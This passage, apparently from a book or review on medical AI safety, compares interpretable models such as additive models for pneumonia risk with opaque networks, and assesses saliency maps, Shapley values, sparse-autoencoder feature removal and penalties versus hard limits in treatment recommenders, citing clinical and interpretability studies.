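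Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind on the records of pneumonia patients. Each record had 46 entries, including age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The software first fitted one curve for each entry, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of entries by how much of the remaining error they explained, and kept the top ten. The whole model therefore consists of 56 graphs.

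To see how a prediction comes about, take a baseline death rate of 10%, which corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Suppose a patient is 86 years old, which adds 0.35, and has a temperature above 41.5°C, which adds about 1. If everything else adds up to zero, the total is −0.85 and the predicted probability of death is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.85}} = 0.30.$$

The doctor can see that the fever contributed most of the increase.

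Reviewers check a curve by comparing its shape with what they know. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86, which is medically plausible. It also has a small jump at 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may be explained by retirement, through changes in activity and health insurance. They attribute a dip above age 100 to the small number of patients that old.

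The heart-rate curve exposed a quirk in the data. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. If another hospital recorded the actual rates, the model would score most of its patients using a part of the curve that had no data to support it. As with the hospital markers on X-rays, testing on held-out records would not reveal this.

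A reviewer can redraw or delete a curve that looks dangerous. The software centres every curve to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of such a repair goes back to a large research project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight.

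The researchers also tried a method that learns if-then rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

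The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where correcting the asthma problem meant changing one weight.

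Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tested each type of model on a newer task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
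|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison includes no new neural network. On this pneumonia dataset, neural networks from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

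The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but the pattern was visible as a graph. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs. A reviewer can delete the graph, so that recorded asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The size of the increase is a medical judgement, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Either repair would probably make the model look slightly worse on the test set, since the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients.

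This is inherently safe design in the proper sense, because the repair removes a named hazard from the rule. However, it leaves in place the model's graphs for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often occur with asthma. The graph for chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, as did a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

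### London's objection

Alex John London, who defends the use of well-tested opaque models, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this case. In his view, the model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than some other patients, given the care that hospitals normally provide. The prediction is biased only as an estimate of how likely patients are to die without treatment, and the records could not be used to estimate that for anyone, because every patient's outcome reflected the treatment they had received.

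London adds that the same model could be useful for a different purpose, such as finding groups of patients who do badly under standard care and might need more care. With detailed records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He concludes that developers should make sure their data suit the decision the model is meant to inform.

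This is a strong objection to the repair, because redrawing the asthma graph corrects the most obvious distortion but leaves all the smaller ones that treatment caused in other groups. The objection is less convincing as an argument against readability. The project did intend to use its predictions to decide on admissions, and the researchers noticed the mismatch because of a rule they could read. They might have reached the same conclusion by thinking carefully about the data, but the graphs for lung disease and chest pain gave later researchers specific suspicions to follow up.

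### Models with too many graphs

People can read an additive model only if it is small enough. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 graphs, so Caruana and colleagues did not present all of it and instead showed how it scored three patients, listing the six graphs that raised each patient's score the most. One patient had a predicted readmission probability of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can check an explanation like that, and unlike a post hoc explanation, it shows the model's actual calculation. But a dangerous graph that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed for years.

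Pairs of variables are hard to interpret even in small models. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the heat maps showing these pairs in common additive models are often too irregular for practitioners to check against medical knowledge. Koike restricts each heat map to a single smooth hump with a simple formula. On six benchmark datasets, the restricted model matched standard additive models without pairs and came close to those with pairs. Making the heat maps readable therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, though six datasets are not many.

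### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models do not work directly on images, because a reviewer would learn nothing from a curve for a single pixel. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates from the image a few concepts that clinicians already use. A second, simpler model then calculates the diagnosis from those concepts alone. The developers need training images that experts have labelled with the concepts as well as the diagnosis. The same design works for signals such as heart tracings, where the concepts might be the lengths of particular intervals.

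Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Suppose a simplified version has two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and calculates

$$\text{grade} = 0.5 + 1.5 \times \text{spurs} + 2 \times \text{narrowing}.$$

For one patient the network estimates 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 2.25. A radiologist sees on the image that the joint is clearly narrowed and changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the grade to 3.85. She can correct this one estimate without overruling the whole model. But the correction applies only to this patient, and the network may make the same mistake on the next one.

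Only the second step is readable, so the network that estimates the concepts can still have faults that people can't see. One such fault is leakage, in which the concept values carry information besides the concepts. Suppose the network gives 0.02 for bone spurs to patients without spurs at one hospital and 0.04 to those at another. A radiologist would read both as "no spurs", but if the developers train the two steps together, the second step can learn to use the difference to identify the hospital. A dozen concept values can carry a good deal of hidden information this way.

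Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had just two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They had it judge whether other digits were odd or even. Neither concept applied to these digits, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it did much better.

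Developers can reduce leakage by training the two steps separately and rounding every concept to yes or no before passing it on. Rounding discards legitimate information about uncertain cases, so it may lower accuracy. Neither measure helps if the network recognises a concept by a shortcut, such as identifying a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, because the answer would look like any other "yes".

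### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The network converts each patch of the new image into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to each stored prototype. Every prototype comes from a real patch in a training image, so people can look at it. The model multiplies the best similarity for each prototype by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. For a breast scan, it might show that the edge of a mass resembles the edge of a known cancer and that this resemblance added 2.1 to the malignancy score. If a reviewer finds a prototype that shows a hospital's metal marker, the developers can remove that prototype.

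A prototype network learns its own measure of similarity, which may not match a person's. Two image patches might look alike to a radiologist because of their outline, while the network might score them as similar because of their brightness. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that image compression people hardly notice can change the similarity scores. A prototype therefore shows reviewers which examples the model uses, but they have to guess which property of each example matters.

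### Rudin's case and the measured accuracy gap

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially on structured data. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also thinks the usual comparisons on a fixed dataset miss much of the benefit of interpretability. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

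Rudin accepts that some important decisions may require an opaque model, but had not come across such a decision by 2018. One obstacle to readable models is that a company charging for each prediction has little reason to sell a rule its customers could write on a card.

Recent comparisons largely support Rudin on tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though this advantage shrank over time. Only 25 of the datasets came from health research, and most of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

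*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, running 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. One of the models is the explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model with pairs. The table compares it with the best opaque model on four of the datasets, with all models at default settings.

| Prediction | Records | Measure | Additive model | Best opaque model |
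|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 71,518 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| Outcome after a heart attack | 1,699 | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.475 | 0.432 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 1,503 | Error (lower is better) | 2.010 | 1.119 |

For diabetes, the gap is much smaller than the variation between test runs. For readmission, the opaque model would correctly order about 12 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients. The gap is larger for predictions after a heart attack, and for wing noise the additive model's error is nearly twice as large as the opaque model's, so the size of the gap depends on the task. Choosing the best of many opaque models after seeing the results also makes them look slightly better than they are.

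Erickson and colleagues tested models on records that resembled the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) also tested models on records that differed from the training data. On 300 ordinary datasets, their additive model ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then removed regions from some datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing regions. On 18 of 22 datasets, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading opaque method based on decision trees.

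This result is promising for hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data, but two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for more than half of the average advantage. The test also left out shortcuts. The model includes every possible pair of inputs, so with the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data it would have 1,035 heat maps, which few reviewers would call readable.

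There is less evidence that readable models match the accuracy of opaque ones on images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reported little or no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays, and Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But concept and prototype models still contain opaque networks, so their results do not show that a fully readable model can be as accurate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep networks as generally the best models when data are plentiful, and additive models as still competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

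### Free text and conversation

Readable models can do small jobs with text. A logistic regression on word counts could flag notes that mention a fall, and a reviewer could read its list of weights. But the model ignores word order, so it struggles to distinguish "chest pain, no fever" from "fever, no chest pain". Language models handle this easily, and no readable model matches them on notes where the meaning depends on context.

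No readable model competes with opaque models in open-ended dialogue. An assistant that answers a patient's questions or summarises a record produces text rather than a single number that someone could split into 56 graphs.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the language model a smaller role. It could extract facts from a doctor's notes, such as whether the patient smokes, and pass them to an additive model that calculates the risk. A doctor could check each fact against the notes. This design is in effect a concept bottleneck for text, and it works for a risk score but cannot replace a conversational assistant.

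### Faults that a reviewer can miss

Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues argue in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (2020) that a transparent model at least gives people a chance to detect biases. People can still overlook them. The researchers of the 1990s had readable models and caught the asthma rule, but they did not recognise the similar problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain. The asthma rule was easier to catch because it contradicted what every doctor knows. Reviewers are much more likely to miss a fault that agrees with their expectations.

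Some faults do not appear in a model's rule. Quinn and colleagues describe an algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though its designers had tried to exclude race. The algorithm used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. Every curve in such a model could look sensible, because the mistake is in the choice of what to predict.

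People can also mistake the associations in readable rules for causes. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces another readable model, cautions that the model's rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts and should not be treated as causal without expert checks. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own graphs. One of their patients had a predicted readmission probability of 93%, and the six largest contributions to that prediction all came from high doses of medicines, most of them part of cancer chemotherapy. The doses were a sign of how ill the patient was, so cutting them would lower the predicted probability but leave the cancer untreated.

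## Looking inside opaque models

Developers with an accurate but opaque network may have no readable model to replace it with, especially for images and free text. They can instead inspect the finished network for hazards and try to remove them. Some use post hoc explanations, and others use mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside the network. Researchers have used both methods to find real faults in networks, but neither can show that a network has no others.

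### Saliency maps

To make the simplest kind of saliency map, software calculates for every pixel $j$

$$s_j = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's score for a diagnosis and $x_j$ is the pixel's brightness. If a slightly brighter pixel would change the pneumonia score a lot, the software colours that pixel strongly. Training involves the same kind of calculation, except that it measures the effect of changing the weights. Simple maps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's later layers and highlights broad regions.

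These maps show where the influential pixels are but not what the network detected there. Cynthia Rudin, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, complains that they do not explain "anything except where the network is looking". For example, if a map highlights the bottom of the left lung, the network may have detected fluid or the drain that a doctor inserted to remove it.

### Shapley values

To explain predictions made from tables of clinical measurements, developers often use Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one patient and the average prediction.

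Take a model that predicts the risk of death from age and blood pressure. Its average prediction is 10%, but it gives 40% to an elderly patient with low blood pressure. To estimate the effect of age alone, the software keeps this patient's age, fills in blood pressures from other patients' records and averages the predictions. It does the same for blood pressure. Suppose the results are as follows:

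| Inputs kept from this patient | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age only | 16% |
| Blood pressure only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

If the software adds age first, age contributes 6 percentage points and blood pressure then contributes 24. In the opposite order, blood pressure contributes 10 and age 20. The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over the two orders:

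$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{6+20}{2} = 13, \qquad \phi_{\text{pressure}} = \frac{24+10}{2} = 17.$$

The two values add up to 30 percentage points, the gap between 10% and 40%. With more inputs, the average covers every possible order. Each pneumonia record has 46 entries, which allow about 70 trillion combinations of kept and filled-in entries, so software usually estimates the values. Filling in entries from other records can also create impossible patients, such as a pregnant man, and the model's predictions for them affect the values.

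Shapley values also leave out how inputs work together. In the example, age alone adds 6 points and blood pressure alone adds 10, so the other 14 points come from the combination. The method splits these 14 points equally between the two inputs. A model that simply added 13 points for old age and 17 for low blood pressure could have the same explanation for this patient but would give different predictions for young patients with low blood pressure.

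Saliency maps and Shapley values are local explanations, meaning that each explains the model's prediction for one patient. To discover a hazard that affects a rare group, someone has to look at the explanations for patients in that group. Global explanations describe the whole model, for example by plotting how its average prediction changes with age, but rare patients have little effect on an average.

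### Tests of explanation methods

Rudin argues that a fully faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, which implies that any simpler explanation is wrong somewhere. To find out how wrong, researchers have tested explanation methods on networks whose behaviour they already knew.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a saliency map that reflects its learning should change completely. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed this test, but some other methods still produced much the same picture, with object outlines clearly visible. A doctor could easily mistake such a picture for a sensible explanation. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and people may still be unable to use the map to find the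 network's faults.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) later examined that problem by planting artefacts in the training images so that the networks learned known shortcuts. The explanation methods were ineffective when users did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was something like a slight blur rather than a distinct object. Some methods also suggested that a network used a shortcut when it did not. These results matter for safety because hospitals most need help with shortcuts that nobody suspects.

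Saliency maps also do little to reveal cues that people cannot see, such as the signs of a patient's race that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* discusses. If a network for detecting pneumonia used such a cue in the lungs, its saliency map would highlight the lungs and look normal.

Explanation methods for text have similar problems. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes work by Bastings and colleagues, who planted artificial words in the training data as shortcuts and found that how well each method detected them depended on the type of shortcut and the method's settings. Methods can also contradict one another. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) proposes treating such disagreement as a warning that an explanation may be unreliable. This seems sensible,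 but agreement is weak reassurance, since every method might highlight the lungs in the race example.

### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and cannot reliably reveal shortcuts. They object to the assumption that opacity is a single problem that needs a single solution. An explanation can be useful for one purpose and useless for another, and scientists often learn from idealised models that are literally false.

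One benefit Hatherley and colleagues describe is functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. A doctor might learn, for instance, that a patient's risk score would fall sharply if one blood test were normal, and so give the score less weight when that test looks unreliable. This could help the doctor catch errors, but only those involving inputs that the explanation covers.

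Hatherley and colleagues also think explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, particularly alongside information about how developers built the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. The additional information seems to provide most of the justification, because a doctor who knows that a system has performed well on similar patients has a good reason to trust it even without a heatmap.

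Their remaining argument is that explanations make doctors working with AI more accurate and better at telling the AI's correct outputs from its mistakes. The evidence for improved accuracy is reasonably good, but the evidence that doctors catch more mistakes is much weaker.

### Heatmaps for radiologists

Hatherley and colleagues rely on an experiment by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In the experiment, 113 US radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays and decided whether a lung lesion was visible. Seven of the images contained lesions. All the radiologists saw a score from the same AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score.

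| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The radiologists detected the same share of lesions in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy patients. These figures work out to about 10 false alarms over the 43 healthy images for radiologists with heatmaps and about 14 for those without. The reduction would spare some patients unnecessary scans without finding more cancers.

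Radiologists overruled a smaller share of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps than without. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so this is weak evidence that heatmaps make radiologists less critical, and it does not support the claim that they make them more critical. Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues as saying that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this fits only a parallel experiment, in which factory workers inspecting circuit boards overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without.

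### Heatmaps from biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the AI has a serious fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

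Each participant first diagnosed two patients without AI, and average accuracy on these was 73.0%. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's news article on the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs.

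The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues cannot rule out a moderate benefit, but most of the loss remained even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body.

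Differences in the models and tasks may help explain why the two experiments had different results. Senoner and colleagues used a model that was right on about 90% of the images, so radiologists could improve by agreeing with it more often. Heatmaps also seemed to help slightly with Jabbour and colleagues' standard model. With the biased models, participants had to notice a fault and reject the prediction, which is a different skill. A heatmap of a suspected lesion also gives a radiologist a specific spot to check, whereas highlighted bones give a doctor little help in deciding whether a patient has pneumonia.

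An earlier study that mixed real explanations with biased ones found a smaller gain. Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason for this, that the biased explanations may have reduced participants' trust in the AI. Lower trust could explain why heatmaps from the standard model helped less, but not why participants still followed the biased models.

Other experiments also give mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The review rated just eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), an expert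 group convened by the UK medicines regulator evaluated the findings of a pilot study. Local explanations increased clinicians' accuracy but also their trust, and the group worried that clinicians would rely on the AI too much.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the features that a network represents and the circuits that turn them into an output. A feature might correspond to a chest drain or an enlarged heart, and a circuit is a set of connected components that perform part of the calculation.

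As a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers usually cannot interpret these individually, because a network can represent more features than it has units. A single unit may respond to chest drains, rib fractures and blurred images, and the information about chest drains may be spread over hundreds of units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns, each belonging to one feature. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a simple version to study images of prostate tissue. It turns a list $z$ of 768 activations into a list $h$ of 3,840 feature strengths, most of which should be zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

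$$h = \max\big(0,\; W_e(z-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d h + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i.$$

The squared term measures how much the rebuilt list $\hat z$ differs from the original. The sum penalizes feature strengths, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features for each image. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, too many features will be active at once to interpret, and if it is too large, the autoencoder will leave out real information.

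To work out what a feature represents, researchers collect the images or passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They can then switch the feature off by subtracting its pattern $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_d$, in proportion to its strength:

$$z' = z - h_i d_i.$$

The rest of the network then runs on $z'$ instead of $z$. If the diagnosis changes, the feature's pattern helped to produce the original diagnosis. This change is better evidence of the feature's role than a correlation between the feature and the diagnosis.

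### Features found in medical models

Early results suggest that medical models contain some recognisable features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. A language model could describe specific features in words.

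A study of a whole set of features was less encouraging. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, examined MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, too many to label by hand, so they had a language model write a description of each feature from 50 examples. They then tested whether a language model could use that description to predict which of 200 other examples would activate the feature.

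Some descriptions worked very well. One feature responded to the placement or removal of chest tubes, and another to the word "however" in reports. But only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The language model received text but no X-rays, so it may have missed the meaning of some features that respond to images.

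Bouzid and colleagues also tried to control the reports by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of a feature's pattern. Even for the most responsive feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended and in no other way. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones. When the researchers strengthened a feature for notifying doctors by telephone, one report gained mentions of a collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung, neither of which was in the original. A developer who edits a network to remove one hazard could therefore introduce another.

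### Attempts to remove a hazard

Whether a network reads the text printed on X-rays is an obvious thing to check, because that text can reveal the hospital. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) looks for this behaviour in image networks with attention heads, which determine how much information the network takes from each part of an image. One head concentrated on a corner containing text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head gave the lungs about 1.5 times as much attention in those images.

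They then switched the head off in a network trained to diagnose chest diseases. This changed 4.9% of predictions for images where the head had focused on text and 5.2% for the others, so the effect was not specific to those images. Switching off three suspicious heads had no specific effect either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network also stores the text elsewhere. That is possible, but the diagnoses may not have depended on the text. The painting test measured attention rather than diagnoses, and the head already behaved this way in a network trained on everyday photographs, so the study did not establish that the head was a hazard.

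Witte and colleagues went further by removing features and retesting the model's predictions. They trained a classifier to tell two tissue scanners apart, used it to rank the autoencoder's features, and set those most typical of one scanner to zero. They then trained a new model on the remaining features to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years.

Removing 256 features gave an AUC of 0.696 on images from the two scanners, compared with 0.693 for the autoencoder with all its features and 0.684 for the original network. On four sets of images prepared or scanned differently, however, the same change left the average AUC slightly below the original network's 0.614. Even removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the average only to 0.622, and on one of the four sets the AUC still fell, from 0.605 to 0.586.

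In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) give the clearest example of finding a hazard, switching it off and retesting. They studied medical models that answer questions about X-rays and sometimes give contradictory answers when a user rephrases a question. In Google's MedGemma 4B, they compared the internal features for 158 pairs of questions that had the same meaning but received opposite answers. One feature often differed sharply within a pair, being strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and almost inactive for casual ones such as "Big heart?" Formal wording made the model more likely to answer no.

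Cancelling the change in this feature completely reversed the contradiction in 23 of the 158 pairs. The researchers then switched the feature off for every question in a larger test. As a simple alternative, they also tried rewriting each question in a standard form before giving it to the model.

| Method | Contradictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
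| Questions rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off a randomly chosen feature had no effect, which suggests the researchers had found something specific. The repair also worked on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, where contradictions fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. But it did not remove the hazard, and it made the model slightly less accurate. Rewriting the questions, which did not require looking inside the network, achieved about two-thirds of the reduction.

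A model that contradicts itself less often is not necessarily safer, either. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that a larger version of MedGemma contradicted itself less often but gave the same answer 85% of the time when they replaced the X-ray with a blank image. It was consistent partly because its answers depended little on the X-ray. Switching off the feature in the smaller model instead made its answers depend slightly more on the image.

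### Hazards outside the list of features

Removing a feature works best when researchers know what they are looking for. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a standard test in which a classifier learns to predict people's professions from data where profession is correlated with gender. Researchers switch off the features linked to gender and measure accuracy on balanced data. They know which features to switch off because they chose the unwanted correlation themselves, whereas a hospital inspecting a purchased model has no list of correlations to check.

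The features that an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance, because training starts from random numbers and a second run can produce a different set. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. They traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, and handling these separately raised the share of matching features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Even matching features may do different things. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) found that removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and settings. Neither study concerned medical models, but medical researchers use the same kind of autoencoder.

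An autoencoder can also miss information while appearing almost perfect. Delisle and Tan describe one that reproduced 99.96% of the variation in a network's activations. Most of that variation came from a single pattern, and the autoencoder missed a third of the rest. A reviewer could examine every feature on the list and still not find a shortcut in the missing part.

The additive model for pneumonia was different because its 56 graphs made up the entire model, so someone who checked all of them had at least seen everything that could affect a prediction. If a reviewer finds and removes ten faulty features from a neural network, they know only that it had at least ten faults. Developers could estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting known shortcuts and counting how many the reviewer finds, but that rate would not cover the kinds of shortcut that nobody thought to plant.

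## Fixed limits and safety training

Developers can make a model safer without finding its faults. They can set a hard limit that makes a dangerous action impossible, or penalise the action during training to make it less likely. A pump limited to 5 units of insulin an hour will not deliver 50, even if a network outputs that rate for reasons nobody understands. A penalty helps only if it changes the model's behaviour and the change holds for new patients.

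### Why a penalty leaves an action possible

Many models that recommend treatments assign a probability to each available action. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust these probabilities for a simulated diabetes recommender:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s) = \text{softmax}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s) + M(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the original probability of action $a$ for a patient in condition $s$, and $M(s,a)$ is a negative number if the action looks risky. The softmax function rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If only one action has a penalty, the formula multiplies the odds of that action by $e^{M}$.

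Suppose the penalty for an overdose is −5, which divides the odds by about 150. If the model gave the overdose a probability of 20%, the penalty lowers it to 0.17%, but a probability of 99.9% falls only to 87%. A finite penalty therefore protects patients least when the model most strongly favours the dangerous action. Setting $M$ to minus infinity creates a hard limit, because the probability becomes zero in both cases. Kwon and colleagues use finite values, so their filter makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

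They also tested eight training methods that build in safety constraints, many by adding penalties. These constraints usually cap the average harm across the training patients. Recommenders that met the constraints in training often broke them on new simulated patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin. Adding the filter, which checks each recommendation during use, increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13% to 14% for the stronger methods.

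### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors in intensive care try to keep these patients' blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but the right doses are often unclear.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works. Its developers divided the records of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks. An algorithm then used more than 40 measurements to sort the blocks into 750 groups, called states. For each state, the system learned which of 25 dose combinations to recommend, receiving a reward when patients survived for 90 days and a negative reward when they died.

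The result is a table of 750 states rather than a neural network, so anyone can look up the recommendation for each one. This makes it a useful test of penalties, because the hazards that remain cannot be due to a network's opacity.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used a safety assurance method called AMLAS to define four hazardous scenarios and counted how often doctors had acted in these ways. In the table, blood pressure means mean arterial pressure, and venous pressure means the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

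| Hazardous action | Patient's condition | Decisions at risk | Unsafe decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
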